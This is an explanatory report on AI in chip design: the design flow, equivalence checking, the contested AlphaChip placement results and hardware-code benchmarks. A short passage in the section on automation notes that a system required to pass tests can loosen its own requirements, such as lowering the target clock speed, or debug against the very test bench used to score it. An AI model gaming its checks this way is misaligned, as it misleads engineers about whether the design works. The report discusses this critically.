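# AI-designed chips and AI-hardware co-design: what the evidence shows so far

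## How a chip is designed and what "designed by AI" can mean

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The largest processors contain tens of billions of transistors. Engineers use a hardware description language, such as Verilog, to describe what the circuit should do. Software then turns the description into logic gates, positions the gates, connects them with wires and produces the patterns that a factory prints onto silicon. This software is called electronic design automation (EDA), and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of it.

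Since about 2020, companies and research groups have added machine learning to chip design. Google has used a learning system to arrange circuit blocks on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are accelerators (chips specialised for AI calculations). Other systems rewrite small circuits, write hardware code from an English description, or turn a page of requirements into a finished layout for a whole small processor. Co-design, a related line of work, involves choosing a chip's design together with the software or AI models that will run on it. The phrase "AI-designed chip" covers all of this, although the AI's share of the work ranges from a few lines of code to nearly everything.

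### From specification to working chip

Bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report from the company Verkor on its chip-designing AI agent. Companies rarely publish schedules for each stage, so most stage durations are rough estimates.

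Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must compute, how fast, and on how much power. Architects then divide the chip into modules and decide how data flows between them. They test these decisions on a system model, an ordinary program in a language such as C++ that imitates the chip's behaviour. For a large chip this takes months. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) explains that an ambiguity in the specification surfaces much later as a low-level symptom, which engineers then struggle to trace back to its origin.

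Next, engineers write the design at register-transfer level (RTL), the usual level of hardware code, which describes how data moves between storage elements on each tick of the chip's clock. Writing RTL for a large chip takes many months and overlaps with verification, which is checking that the design meets its specification. Engineers wrap each module in a test bench, a program that supplies inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, and simulate the module tick by tick. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification took roughly half of project time. On a project of 18 to 36 months, that would be 9 to 18 months.

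A synthesis tool then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. The tool chooses among several versions of each gate, and the faster ones are larger. A run takes minutes for a small module and hours for a big one. A mathematical comparison of the netlist and the RTL confirms that the tool has not changed the circuit's behaviour.

Physical design begins with macro placement, which determines where large blocks, such as memories, go on the layout. Place and route then sets the position of every cell (a single gate or storage element) and the path of every wire. Engineers check the result with timing analysis, which computes whether every signal arrives before the next clock tick at high and low temperatures and voltages. Often some signals arrive late, so the team moves blocks or rewrites RTL and tries again. One run on a large block takes hours to days,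 and the full cycle of revisions takes months.

The design goes through some weeks of final checks, called signoff, before the handover. *ChipOmni* (2026), which describes an AI agent that laid out a small processor system, lists the typical checks: the layout contains no shapes that break the factory's rules, its wiring matches the netlist, and the circuit meets its timing requirements. A chip can pass all of these and still compute the wrong thing, because signoff compares the layout with the netlist and the factory's rules. Verification checks whether the netlist does what the customer wanted.

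Tape-out is the handover of the finished design to the factory. Changes become very expensive after tape-out because the factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuit. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) estimates that one set for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million. Wafer fabrication takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks on advanced processes, according to 2021 industry figures that Wang (2026) cites in *Between Spark and Silicon*. The factory then saws the wafer into separate chips and mounts them in packages. ECIA, the electronic components industry's trade association, puts the total time, including assembly, testing and transport, at 12 weeks to more than six months.

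When the first samples arrive, engineers power them on, boot software and vary the voltage and temperature. This stage, called bring-up, takes weeks if all goes well. It tests the design, while production testing, which every later unit must pass, looks for manufacturing defects. If bring-up exposes a design fault, the team corrects it, orders a numbered revision called a stepping (B0 after A0, for example) and waits for the factory to make new chips.

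Most teams have to do this. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives an earlier figure of 24% and a historical figure of about 30%. These numbers deserve some caution because Siemens sells verification software, the respondents graded their own projects, and 5% of the 320 people in that group is sixteen people. The survey also changed how it recruits in 2024, so only the 2024 and 2026 figures are directly comparable. Still, the decline is hard to dismiss, and it has a plausible cause. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail even though every block passes its own checks, because firmware, power management and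 real workloads interact in ways that no team had written down.

Volume production comes last, and it can take longer than producing the first samples. Intel (2024) announced in August 2024 that Panther Lake, a processor for personal computers, had booted an operating system less than two quarters after tape-out. Fourteen months later, Intel (2025) was still preparing to ramp up to high volume, with broad availability due in January 2026, nearly two years after tape-out. Panther Lake was among the first products on a new manufacturing process, so a chip on a mature process should take less time.

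### Power, performance and area

Engineers judge a finished circuit by its power (how much electricity it draws), performance (how fast it runs) and area (how much silicon it covers), together called PPA. Smaller chips cost less to make because more of them fit on a wafer.

A multiplier is an example of how a design choice affects all three. To multiply two binary numbers of *n* digits, the circuit multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, then adds up the *n* × *n* small products, as in long multiplication. Each small product needs its own gate, and the additions need a similar number of adders, so the area grows roughly as *n*². Halving the number of digits cuts the area to about a quarter.

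AI chips save area by using number formats with fewer significant digits. A floating-point number keeps these digits in its mantissa, and the size of a multiplier grows with the square of the mantissa's width. WikiChip gives the relative sizes as 576 (24²) for the 32-bit format, 121 (11²) for the older 16-bit format, and 64 (8²) for bfloat16, the 16-bit format Google chose for its TPUs. By this rule, a bfloat16 multiplier needs 53% of the area of the older 16-bit one and 11% of the area of the 32-bit one. These figures are close to the real ratios, which Google Cloud puts at about a half and an eighth. The smaller multiplier also uses less power, because fewer gates switch, and can run faster, because there are fewer products to add.

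The smaller multiplier is less precise, and PPA does not measure precision, so a PPA figure means little until one knows what the circuit still has to do. Google accepted the lower precision because, in its experience, neural networks trained about as well with the narrower format.

### Testing a circuit and proving it

Simulation checks a circuit only on the inputs that somebody tries. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

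Equivalence checking uses proof instead of trials. A logic solver determines whether any input could make two versions of a circuit produce different outputs. It returns either a proof that none can or a counterexample, a specific input for which the outputs differ. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes systems that feed this result directly back to a language model for its next attempt. Circuits with memory are harder to check because their outputs also depend on earlier inputs. Tools often check only a limited number of clock ticks, so they can miss differences that appear later. The proof in *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for hardware code, holds only up to a set number of ticks, and the audit method in *ChipArc* (2026) looks for differences within 20 ticks of reset.

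In one benchmark, 44.2% of the language-model designs that had passed their test benches failed formal equivalence checking, a result cited in *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026). Some of these designs may still be correct, because a strict check also flags harmless differences, such as an extra clock cycle of delay that the specification allows. *ChipArc* therefore checks each difference against the specification and counts an error only if the input is legal and the output is supposed to be valid at that moment.

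An equivalence proof also doesn't show that the reference circuit is correct. If the reference has a bug, a new circuit proven equivalent to it has the same bug.

### Three kinds of system

People in chip design use "AI" to mean different things. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) counted established machine learning and optimisation techniques as AI, along with generative models. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, went further, saying in Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* that EDA "has always been a type of AI" because it automated what people did. It helps to separate the systems by how they arrive at a design.

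The oldest approach is to search for a design with a good score. Simulated annealing, which dates from 1983, starts with some layout, makes a small random change such as swapping two blocks, and recomputes the score, where lower is better. It keeps every improvement, and it keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T starts high and falls slowly, so the search can escape poor layouts early on and accepts fewer harmful changes later. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, alters them at random, and uses the best ones to produce the next round. Neither method needs training, and neither applies experience from one chip to the next.

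Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make the choices. In Google's AlphaChip, the network places one block after another and receives a score for the complete layout. Training then makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) lists AlphaChip's method as reinforcement learning with pre-training, which means training the network on other circuits first, in the hope that a new chip will take less work. Pre-training also takes computing time, which a fair comparison has to include.

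Language models work on text, and much of chip design is text: specifications, RTL, test benches, scripts for the EDA tools and the reports those tools produce. Youngman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: a generator writes code in one pass, an agent runs tools on its code and revises it, and an orchestrator also decides which tool or stage comes next. In an example from Krishna and colleagues, an agent compared its simulated processor with a trusted software model of the same instruction set and found a value in the wrong register. It turned the recorded signals into a table, wrote a Python script to search them, and traced the fault to a jump. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and failed to cancel it.

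A single system can combine these kinds. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs, uses an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how an evaluator compiles and scores each changed program, and only the top-ranked correct programs return to the pool.

Some authors rank systems by autonomy instead. *From Pragmas to Partners* (February 2026) proposes levels for tools that turn C++ into hardware, from L0 (manual work) to L5 (a "silicon partner"). It placed most systems of the time at L1 or L2, meaning assistants and automatic tuners. A month later, Krishna and colleagues published their agent, which went from requirements to layout without human intervention. Autonomy is a poor guide to a chip's quality, though, because a simple annealer under close supervision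 can improve a product that ships in the millions, and an agent that works alone for days can produce a mediocre processor.

### Why some tasks suit automation

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei offers "verifier's law", a rule of thumb that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. A task meets his five conditions if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

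Shrinking a small arithmetic circuit comes close to meeting all five. An equivalence checker determines whether the new version is correct, so it hardly matters how the system found it. A synthesis run measures the circuit's area, and engineers can test a thousand candidates in parallel. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, Google DeepMind (2025) required the change to pass functional verification first.

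Macro placement suits automated search less well because the true score, the chip's power, performance and area (PPA) after place and route, can take days to compute. Systems therefore search with a proxy cost, a quick estimate of layout quality, and can lower it a lot without improving the chip. Architecture suits automated search even less, since an architecture's value depends on software that may not exist yet.

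An ambiguous specification removes the check. In Wang's example, the instruction "preserve throughput" could mean one transfer on every tick, a certain average rate under bursts of traffic, or a guaranteed maximum delay. A language model can base both the design and its tests on the same reading, so the design passes even if the engineer meant something else. Wang calls this "internally coherent and externally wrong". Asking for the best AI chip without defining "best" is the same mistake on a larger scale, and Markov predicted to Tom's Hardware that it would lead to a game of "whack-a-mole".

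Tests can fail to match the specification in small tasks too. *RTLLM*, a widely used set of test problems, contains a frequency divider whose test bench assumes division by six, a number not given in the specification. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) traced three of its system's six unsolved tasks to such contradictions between specification and test. Tests can also be wrong when the model writes them. In a case from *VHDLSuite* (2026), a model had put a wrong expected value into its own test bench, and the important fix was to correct that constant.

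A system that has to pass tests can also loosen the requirements, for instance by lowering the target clock speed. Wang proposes letting the system read the test results but not edit the tests or constraints. That seems right, and it costs little compared with a set of masks.

### Grading a claim

Claims about AI-designed chips rest on evidence of very different strength. Six grades cover nearly all of them.

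| Grade | What happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on a benchmark | A system solved set tasks and a script marked the answers | Larger designs; errors that the script misses |
| Simulated | The design ran in software against tests or a reference model | Untried inputs; real speed, power and area |
| Run on an FPGA | The design ran on a reprogrammable chip, without custom manufacture | PPA as a dedicated chip |
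| Laid out | Place and route produced a full layout that passed final checks | Whether physical samples work |
| Manufactured | A factory made samples and engineers tested them | Reliability, cost and behaviour across many units |
| In volume production | A company makes the chip in quantity | Whether the AI's part made it any better |

The order is only approximate. Many designs go to layout without ever running on an FPGA, and the two are also useful for different things, since an FPGA can run real software for hours, while a layout gives credible figures for area and speed. Some layouts cannot be manufactured as they stand. Krishna and colleagues, for example, used ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers.

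A grade applies only to the part of the chip that the AI designed. If a learning system placed some of the blocks in a TPU that Google mass-produces, the placement of those blocks has reached volume production, but the rest of the chip was designed in the usual way.

None of the six grades shows whether the AI did better than the alternative. A chip's use in a million servers shows that the AI's contribution was good enough to ship, but a conventional tool might have done the same job better and faster. A separate question for every claim is whether someone independent has compared the result with a strong alternative. Human engineers are often a weak one. According to Markov, placement algorithms now routinely outperform human designers, so a system that beats people at placement may still lose to software that companies already own. A strong alternative is the best existing tool, used by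 people who know how to use it, on the same circuit and with PPA measured after place and route. Both sides also need comparable resources, and Wang warns that equal wall-clock time does not guarantee this if one side used more processors, software licences or human review.

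## Controlled comparisons: AI placement of circuit blocks

Researchers have run more head-to-head tests of macro placement than of any other use of AI in chip design. Most of these tests concern AlphaChip, which Google researchers first described in 2020. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU, but most outside tests have found that older methods do as well or better with a small fraction of the computation. The two sides have argued about those tests for more than four years.

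### How AlphaChip places a block

Designers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can hold a few hundred macros and, in the space around them, millions of small standard cells. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) treated the layout of a block as a single-player game.

AlphaChip lays a grid over the block, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. A partitioning program first groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters of closely connected cells. AlphaChip then places the macros one at a time, largest first, because a big memory may not fit once the small ones are placed. For each macro, a neural network takes in the circuit's connections and the positions chosen so far, and gives every grid square a probability. A mask removes the squares where the macro would overlap another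 or pack the area too tightly. AlphaChip picks one of the remaining squares at random, weighted by probability, and centres the macro on it.

After the last macro, a simpler method positions the clusters. It treats the connections as springs that pull items together, and pushes overlapping items apart. Only now does the network get its reward:

R = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The program estimates wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around all the points a wire must connect and adding the rectangle's width and height. A wire joining the points (2, 3), (7, 5) and (4, 9) needs a rectangle 5 wide and 6 high, so its estimated length is 11. Congestion is the share of wiring capacity in use, averaged over the most crowded tenth of the grid. Density measures how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count. The sum in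 brackets is the proxy cost, and lower is better.

Training uses the proxy in place of PPA after place and route, which takes too long to measure. In an earlier preprint, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote that training needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours per full evaluation, running 100,000 evaluations one after another would take 114 years.

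For the 2021 results, Google pre-trained the network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, using 20 graphics processors (GPUs), and then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours on 16 GPUs. Pre-training took 960 GPU-hours, and each new block took up to 96 more. Averaged over all the blocks a company lays out, the pre-training adds much less computation per block for a company with dozens of blocks than for one with only a few.

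### The 2021 claim

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to those that human designers took months to make. They compared AlphaChip's layouts of five TPU blocks with those that Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and those from RePlAce, academic software from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD). RePlAce moves all components at once, as if they were electric charges repelling each other.

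The RePlAce layouts of three blocks were unusable because signals arrived too late or wires were too crowded. The comparison with the engineers' layouts was closer. The latest signal was less late in AlphaChip's layouts on all five blocks, but the engineers' layouts did better on three blocks in total negative slack, which adds up the delays of all late signals. On one block, AlphaChip's total was 170 nanoseconds and the engineers' was 98, a difference that is hard to call "comparable". AlphaChip's layouts used less power on three blocks and less wire on three.

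Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, which here swaps, shifts or mirrors macros at random. They reported that AlphaChip beat it, but gave only proxy costs for that comparison. They published no results for commercial placement tools.

### The first re-tests

A second team at Google checked the work in a critical manuscript, *Stronger Baselines*, which Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at UCSD date to March 2022. Igor Markov's 2024 review of the dispute, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, summarises it. The team tested AlphaChip's method on 20 TPU blocks and on 17 public IBM circuits from a 2004 benchmark. It gave annealing two more kinds of random change, a better starting layout and as much computing time as AlphaChip. Annealing then usually reached a lower proxy cost in less time, and pre-training AlphaChip made little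 difference.

On one of the IBM circuits, AlphaChip's layout needed 60% more wire than RePlAce's. Markov blames the coarse grid, which forces small macros apart. He also thinks the original comparison misused RePlAce by giving it clusters of cells when it was built to handle individual cells.

Google declined to publish the manuscript. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report that an internal committee found the manuscript's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They say AlphaChip beat the improved annealing when run with short scripts they gave the committee. They also point out that Markov co-wrote the manuscript without saying so in the review, and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. These complaints are fair, but anyone can run the 17 public circuits, and annealing also won when the UCSD group ran them with its own annealing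 program.

That group's first paper came out in 2023. Google had released code for AlphaChip in January 2022 as Circuit Training, but it left out its annealing program and the TPU blocks, and provided two key functions only in compiled form. Cheng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts, then ran tests on three open designs in 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre technologies: Ariane, a small processor; BlackParrot, a processor with four cores; and MemPool Group, part of a processor with many cores. Markov ranks Cadence's commercial placer first for quality of results, annealing second and AlphaChip third. He gave Communications of the ACM running times of 32 hours for AlphaChip, 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for the Cadence tool (*Updates Spark Uproar*).

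Google's clustering step used a rough layout from a commercial tool, a detail missing from the 2021 paper. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that this layout improved some results by up to 10%, which would mean that the commercial tool accounted for part of AlphaChip's success. Later tests did not reproduce this gain. Goldie and colleagues removed the rough layout on a TPU block and saw no loss, and neither did Cheng and colleagues when they repeated their own test with newer code and another version of Ariane.

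### The addendum and Google's reply

*Nature*, which had published the 2021 paper, put a warning on it in September 2023 and began an investigation. Goldie and colleagues quote the editor's conclusion of April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the Google researchers. The investigation cleared the paper as a publication but did not produce a public comparison with other tools.

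Google introduced the name AlphaChip in the same month and released a pre-trained network. The network was trained on 20 TPU blocks, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, although Google advises users to pre-train on their own blocks. Markov objected that Google had kept the training blocks private, so nobody could check whether a test circuit was among them. He was also unconvinced by the addendum's new experiment, which used a single private TPU block.

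Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks and got none. It reported a comparison by Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, that covered layouts of 18 chips. On average, AlphaChip's layouts needed 35% more wire than RePlAce's, and annealing's needed 17% more than RePlAce's. Madden took the AlphaChip figures from the UCSD tests of the earlier code, so they don't measure how well the released network works.

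In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie and colleagues argued that the UCSD group had not tested their method. They said the group had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training early and chosen outdated technologies. They compared skipping pre-training to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing system, by a version that had never seen a game of Go.

They also described an unpublished study from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer in charge ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings before anyone learned which method had made each layout. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. This is the best evidence on Google's side because the study was blind, used real products and judged final results. But Goldie and colleagues say that licence terms prevent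 them from publishing a comparison with the commercial tools, so outsiders can't check how well Google configured those tools.

### The updated assessment

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues answered with *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, an expanded version of their 2023 study whose text dates from November 2025. They ran the three open designs in three technologies, nine cases in all, and added a 7-nanometre process. They started AlphaChip both from Google's released network and from scratch. After each method placed the macros, the same Cadence software placed the remaining cells, routed the wires and measured the result.

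They also improved their annealing program. It runs 80 searches in parallel, and at nine points during the run it copies the best eight layouts over all the others. The search runs on one server and finishes within 12 hours.

Annealing had the best proxy cost in 6 of the 9 cases. AlphaChip won the other 3, all on MemPool Group, the largest design. Annealing also needed less wire than AlphaChip in 7 of the 9 cases. Cheng and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat annealing on total negative slack, the timing measure, in 6 of the 9 cases, but their results table shows only 5. Human experts beat AlphaChip in 5 of the 6 cases on the two larger designs.

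On quality alone, annealing's lead over AlphaChip is modest. Scores of 6 out of 9 are weak evidence in either direction, because a fair coin gives six or more heads in nine tosses about a quarter of the time, and these nine cases are three designs repeated. AlphaChip's timing results also vary a lot. Three runs on Ariane with identical settings gave totals of 164, 228 and 355 nanoseconds.

The Cadence tool's lead is harder to explain away. It needed less wire than AlphaChip in all nine cases, by as much as 34%, and had better total timing in six. The test may have favoured it, because the procedure used the Cadence layout to guide synthesis, so every method received a netlist optimised around the Cadence tool's macro positions. That could explain part of a small gap, but probably not a gap of 34%.

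Goldie and colleagues had objected that comparing a 2020 method with later commercial software was unfair. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the 2019 and 2020 versions of the Cadence placer on Ariane in the 7-nanometre process. Both versions needed about 13% less wire than AlphaChip, but AlphaChip had better total timing than either.

### What the layouts cost

The BlackParrot design in 45-nanometre technology shows how far apart the computing costs are. To put all methods on one scale, Cheng and colleagues counted a GPU as ten ordinary processors, the same rate that Google's researchers had used. AlphaChip trained on 8 GPUs, while 256 processes generated practice layouts for it:

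(8 × 10 + 256) × 64.01 hours ≈ 21,507 CPU-hours

Annealing used 80 processor threads for 11.2 hours, or 896 CPU-hours. The Cadence tool used 8 threads for 20 minutes, or 2.64 CPU-hours. AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing and about 8,000 times as much as the Cadence tool, not counting Google's pre-training.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds late) | CPU-hours |
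|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from Google's released network | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | under 12 hours of work |

Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip for up to twice as many rounds as Google's instructions suggest. Even if its total computation were halved, AlphaChip would still use 12 times as much as annealing.

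The AlphaChip run costs about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36 at the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, both trivial beside the cost of developing a chip. The waiting time matters more, because engineers change the circuit and lay it out again many times. A team that gets a new layout in 20 minutes can try far more ideas than one that waits two and a half days. Cheng and colleagues estimate that their machines train AlphaChip about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's, so the run would still take about a day on Google's hardware.

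### Google's objections and the new test

Cheng and colleagues answer each of Google's objections in a table and list the remaining gaps as "None" for every one, but some gaps remain.

| Google's objection to the 2023 test | What changed in the new test | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used Google's released network, and pre-trained new networks on variants of the test designs | Pre-training on a large private collection of similar blocks, as Google does |
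| Too little computing: 26 processes generating layouts against Google's 512, and 8 GPUs against 16 | 256 processes, still 8 GPUs | Google's full 2021 hardware |
| Old technologies: 45 and 12 nanometres | Added an academic 7-nanometre process and Google's own 7-nanometre version of Ariane | Full results on a commercial process below 10 nanometres |
| Training stopped too early | Up to 400 rounds instead of 200, with repeats after failures | Why some runs fail |

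The objection about computing power now looks weak. Google's researchers wrote in 2022 that 8 GPUs were enough for the best results if the training batches were large enough, and that extra processes generating layouts mainly save time. Cheng and colleagues used the recommended batch size. On Google's version of Ariane, they reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 from Google's published run, so they evidently ran the software properly.

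On the ordinary Ariane design, a network trained from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as the pre-trained ones, whereas Google's researchers had reported a fivefold difference. On a circuit made of four copies of Ariane, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed every time, while Google's released pre-trained network succeeded. Pre-training can therefore determine whether AlphaChip works at all on a large block. Even with pre-training, AlphaChip took 189 hours on this circuit, while annealing took 10 and found a layout with 12% less wire.

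The networks that the UCSD group pre-trained itself produced worse layouts than the one Google released. Pre-training worked on sets of three or four variants of the MemPool Group design but failed on sets of five or seven. Google may know how to avoid these problems, but it has not explained how in its public instructions.

The 7-nanometre tests also have limits. No factory offers the academic process, ASAP7. Google's version of Ariane lacks the timing data needed for full place and route, so Cheng and colleagues could compare only wirelength and proxy cost on it, and annealing beat AlphaChip on both.

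Two larger gaps remain. One is that the main comparison omits the version of the method Google now recommends. Goldie and colleagues now advise positioning the standard cells with DREAMPlace, a fast placement program that runs on GPUs, instead of the published spring method. Cheng and colleagues left this hybrid out because they wanted to test the 2021 claims, not a mixture with techniques already known to work. They did run it on three designs at a reviewer's suggestion, but the reviewers later advised against including the results, which are now in the group's online repository. Omitting the hybrid makes sense for judging the 2021 paper, but an engineer choosing a tool today would want to see it in the main comparison.

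The comparisons also don't cover Google's private designs. AlphaChip may work better on TPU blocks, especially after pre-training on earlier versions of the same blocks. Markov considers this a valid use because companies revise a design many times. He cites a 2022 study by Google researchers in which pre-training improved quality only when it used earlier versions of the target block. Outside groups can't test whether AlphaChip works better on TPU blocks without access to those blocks.

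### Proxy cost and the finished chip

In the BlackParrot table, the human experts' placement has the worst proxy cost but the best timing, and the reverse is true of annealing.

To measure this mismatch, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with low proxy costs through place and route. They then compared the ranking by proxy cost with the rankings by final results, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of layouts and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack. Given two of these layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost therefore had less wire about 70% of the time, but better total timing only about 55% of the time.

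Goldie and colleagues responded to a similar result in the 2023 paper by saying that machine learning often relies on rough substitutes for the real goal, as when language models learn by predicting the next word. They also objected that Cheng and colleagues had considered only layouts with low proxy costs. Leaving out the bad layouts does make any correlation look weaker, and the proxy is probably a good way to separate terrible layouts from decent ones. But much of the search involves choosing among decent layouts, where the proxy gives almost no guidance on timing. This also limits what AlphaChip could gain from more computing power, because a longer search would mostly lower the proxy cost.

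### AlphaChip in Google's own chips

Goldie and colleagues report that Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts to the factory in the TPU v5e, 15 in the TPU v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth TPU generation. Google also adopted seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that AlphaChip's layouts used less wire than the TPU design team's in all three TPU generations, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

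Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed, to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project. They say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts. They are probably right that Google would not knowingly ship bad layouts in its most important chips. The engineers also seem to have found the tool useful, since they used it on a growing number of blocks.

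That does not make AlphaChip better than the alternatives. Google's published production figures compare it with human designers, and in the UCSD tests the commercial tool's layouts used less wire than the human experts' in every case. According to Markov, Google's TPU process refined the production layouts with simulated annealing, so that older method may deserve some of the credit. To settle this, Google would have to lay out the same TPU blocks with AlphaChip, annealing and current commercial tools, and publish the final results.

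### Other AI placers

Other learning-based placement systems have had problems similar to AlphaChip's. ChiPBench, a benchmark from researchers in China, runs placement methods through the complete design process and measures the finished layouts. According to Markov, the 2024 version compared seven methods on 20 circuits, seven of which contained macros. The machine-learning methods did worse on final chip measurements than RePlAce, DREAMPlace and AutoDMP, a program that automatically tunes DREAMPlace's settings. The researchers could not provide results for AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues add that most papers on newer reinforcement-learning placers use old contest circuits and do not report PPA after routing, so the claimed gains may not appear in the finished chip.

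Learning may be more useful as an addition to a conventional placer. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Chip Macro Placement*, a Stanford student project by Hagenlocker, Herrmann and Schreyögg, started from RePlAce's layout and used a small learned model to choose sequences of moves to improve it. The system beat annealing on all 17 of the old IBM circuits and RePlAce on 16. These wins are only on proxy cost, which the results above give good reason to distrust.

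### Where the dispute stands

Neither side has withdrawn its claims. The 2021 paper remains published with its addendum, and its two lead authors have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no one outside Google who had published a reproduction of the paper's claims. Their own study has since passed peer review at a leading design automation journal, which removes another of Google's objections to the 2023 version. They also have an interest in the outcome because Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, but they have published their code and data, and other researchers have replicated their annealing results.

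Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google engineer who worked on *Stronger Baselines*, sued Google after it dismissed him in 2022, alleging that it was retaliating against him for objecting to fraudulent claims about the chip research. Goldie and colleagues deny any fraud and quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee admitted he had no evidence for his suspicion. In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the case, as The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer's whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023) reported. The judge found Chatterjee's claims detailed enough to proceed but did not decide whether they were true. There appears to be no public report of a verdict or settlement since.

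## Benchmarks: how well language models write hardware code

Engineers have to write a circuit as RTL before it can be placed, and language models have become much better at writing RTL since 2023. Researchers track this progress with benchmarks, which are sets of design problems that a script can grade. The strongest agents now solve nearly every problem in the best-known benchmarks, but those problems are easier than real chip design, and some of the designs that pass are wrong.

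### How a benchmark marks a design

A typical problem consists of a written specification and a list of the module's inputs and outputs. The model writes the Verilog. A script compiles the code and simulates it with a test bench the model has not seen. The design passes if every check succeeds, and the pass rate is the share of problems the model solves.

Models give different answers to the same question, so researchers usually collect several. They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes. If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the usual estimate, as given in *VClare* (2026), is

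pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. Suppose 3 of 10 answers pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten answers, and 21 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

In practice the gap is smaller, because a model solves some problems every time and others never. *RTL-Interact* (2026) reports 48.7% at pass@1 and 68.9% at pass@5 for its model on one hard benchmark. The higher figure is useful to an engineer only if there is a way to tell which of the five attempts is correct.

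Agents complicate the scoring further because they read the errors and try again, sometimes dozens of times. If the official test bench supplies those errors, the agent is debugging its code against the same tests used to score it.

### From VerilogEval to CVDP

The two classic benchmarks date from 2023. VerilogEval has 156 small exercises, and the second version of RTLLM has 50 somewhat larger designs. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o had the best single-attempt score on VerilogEval's second version, at 63%, and that agents had reached 94%.

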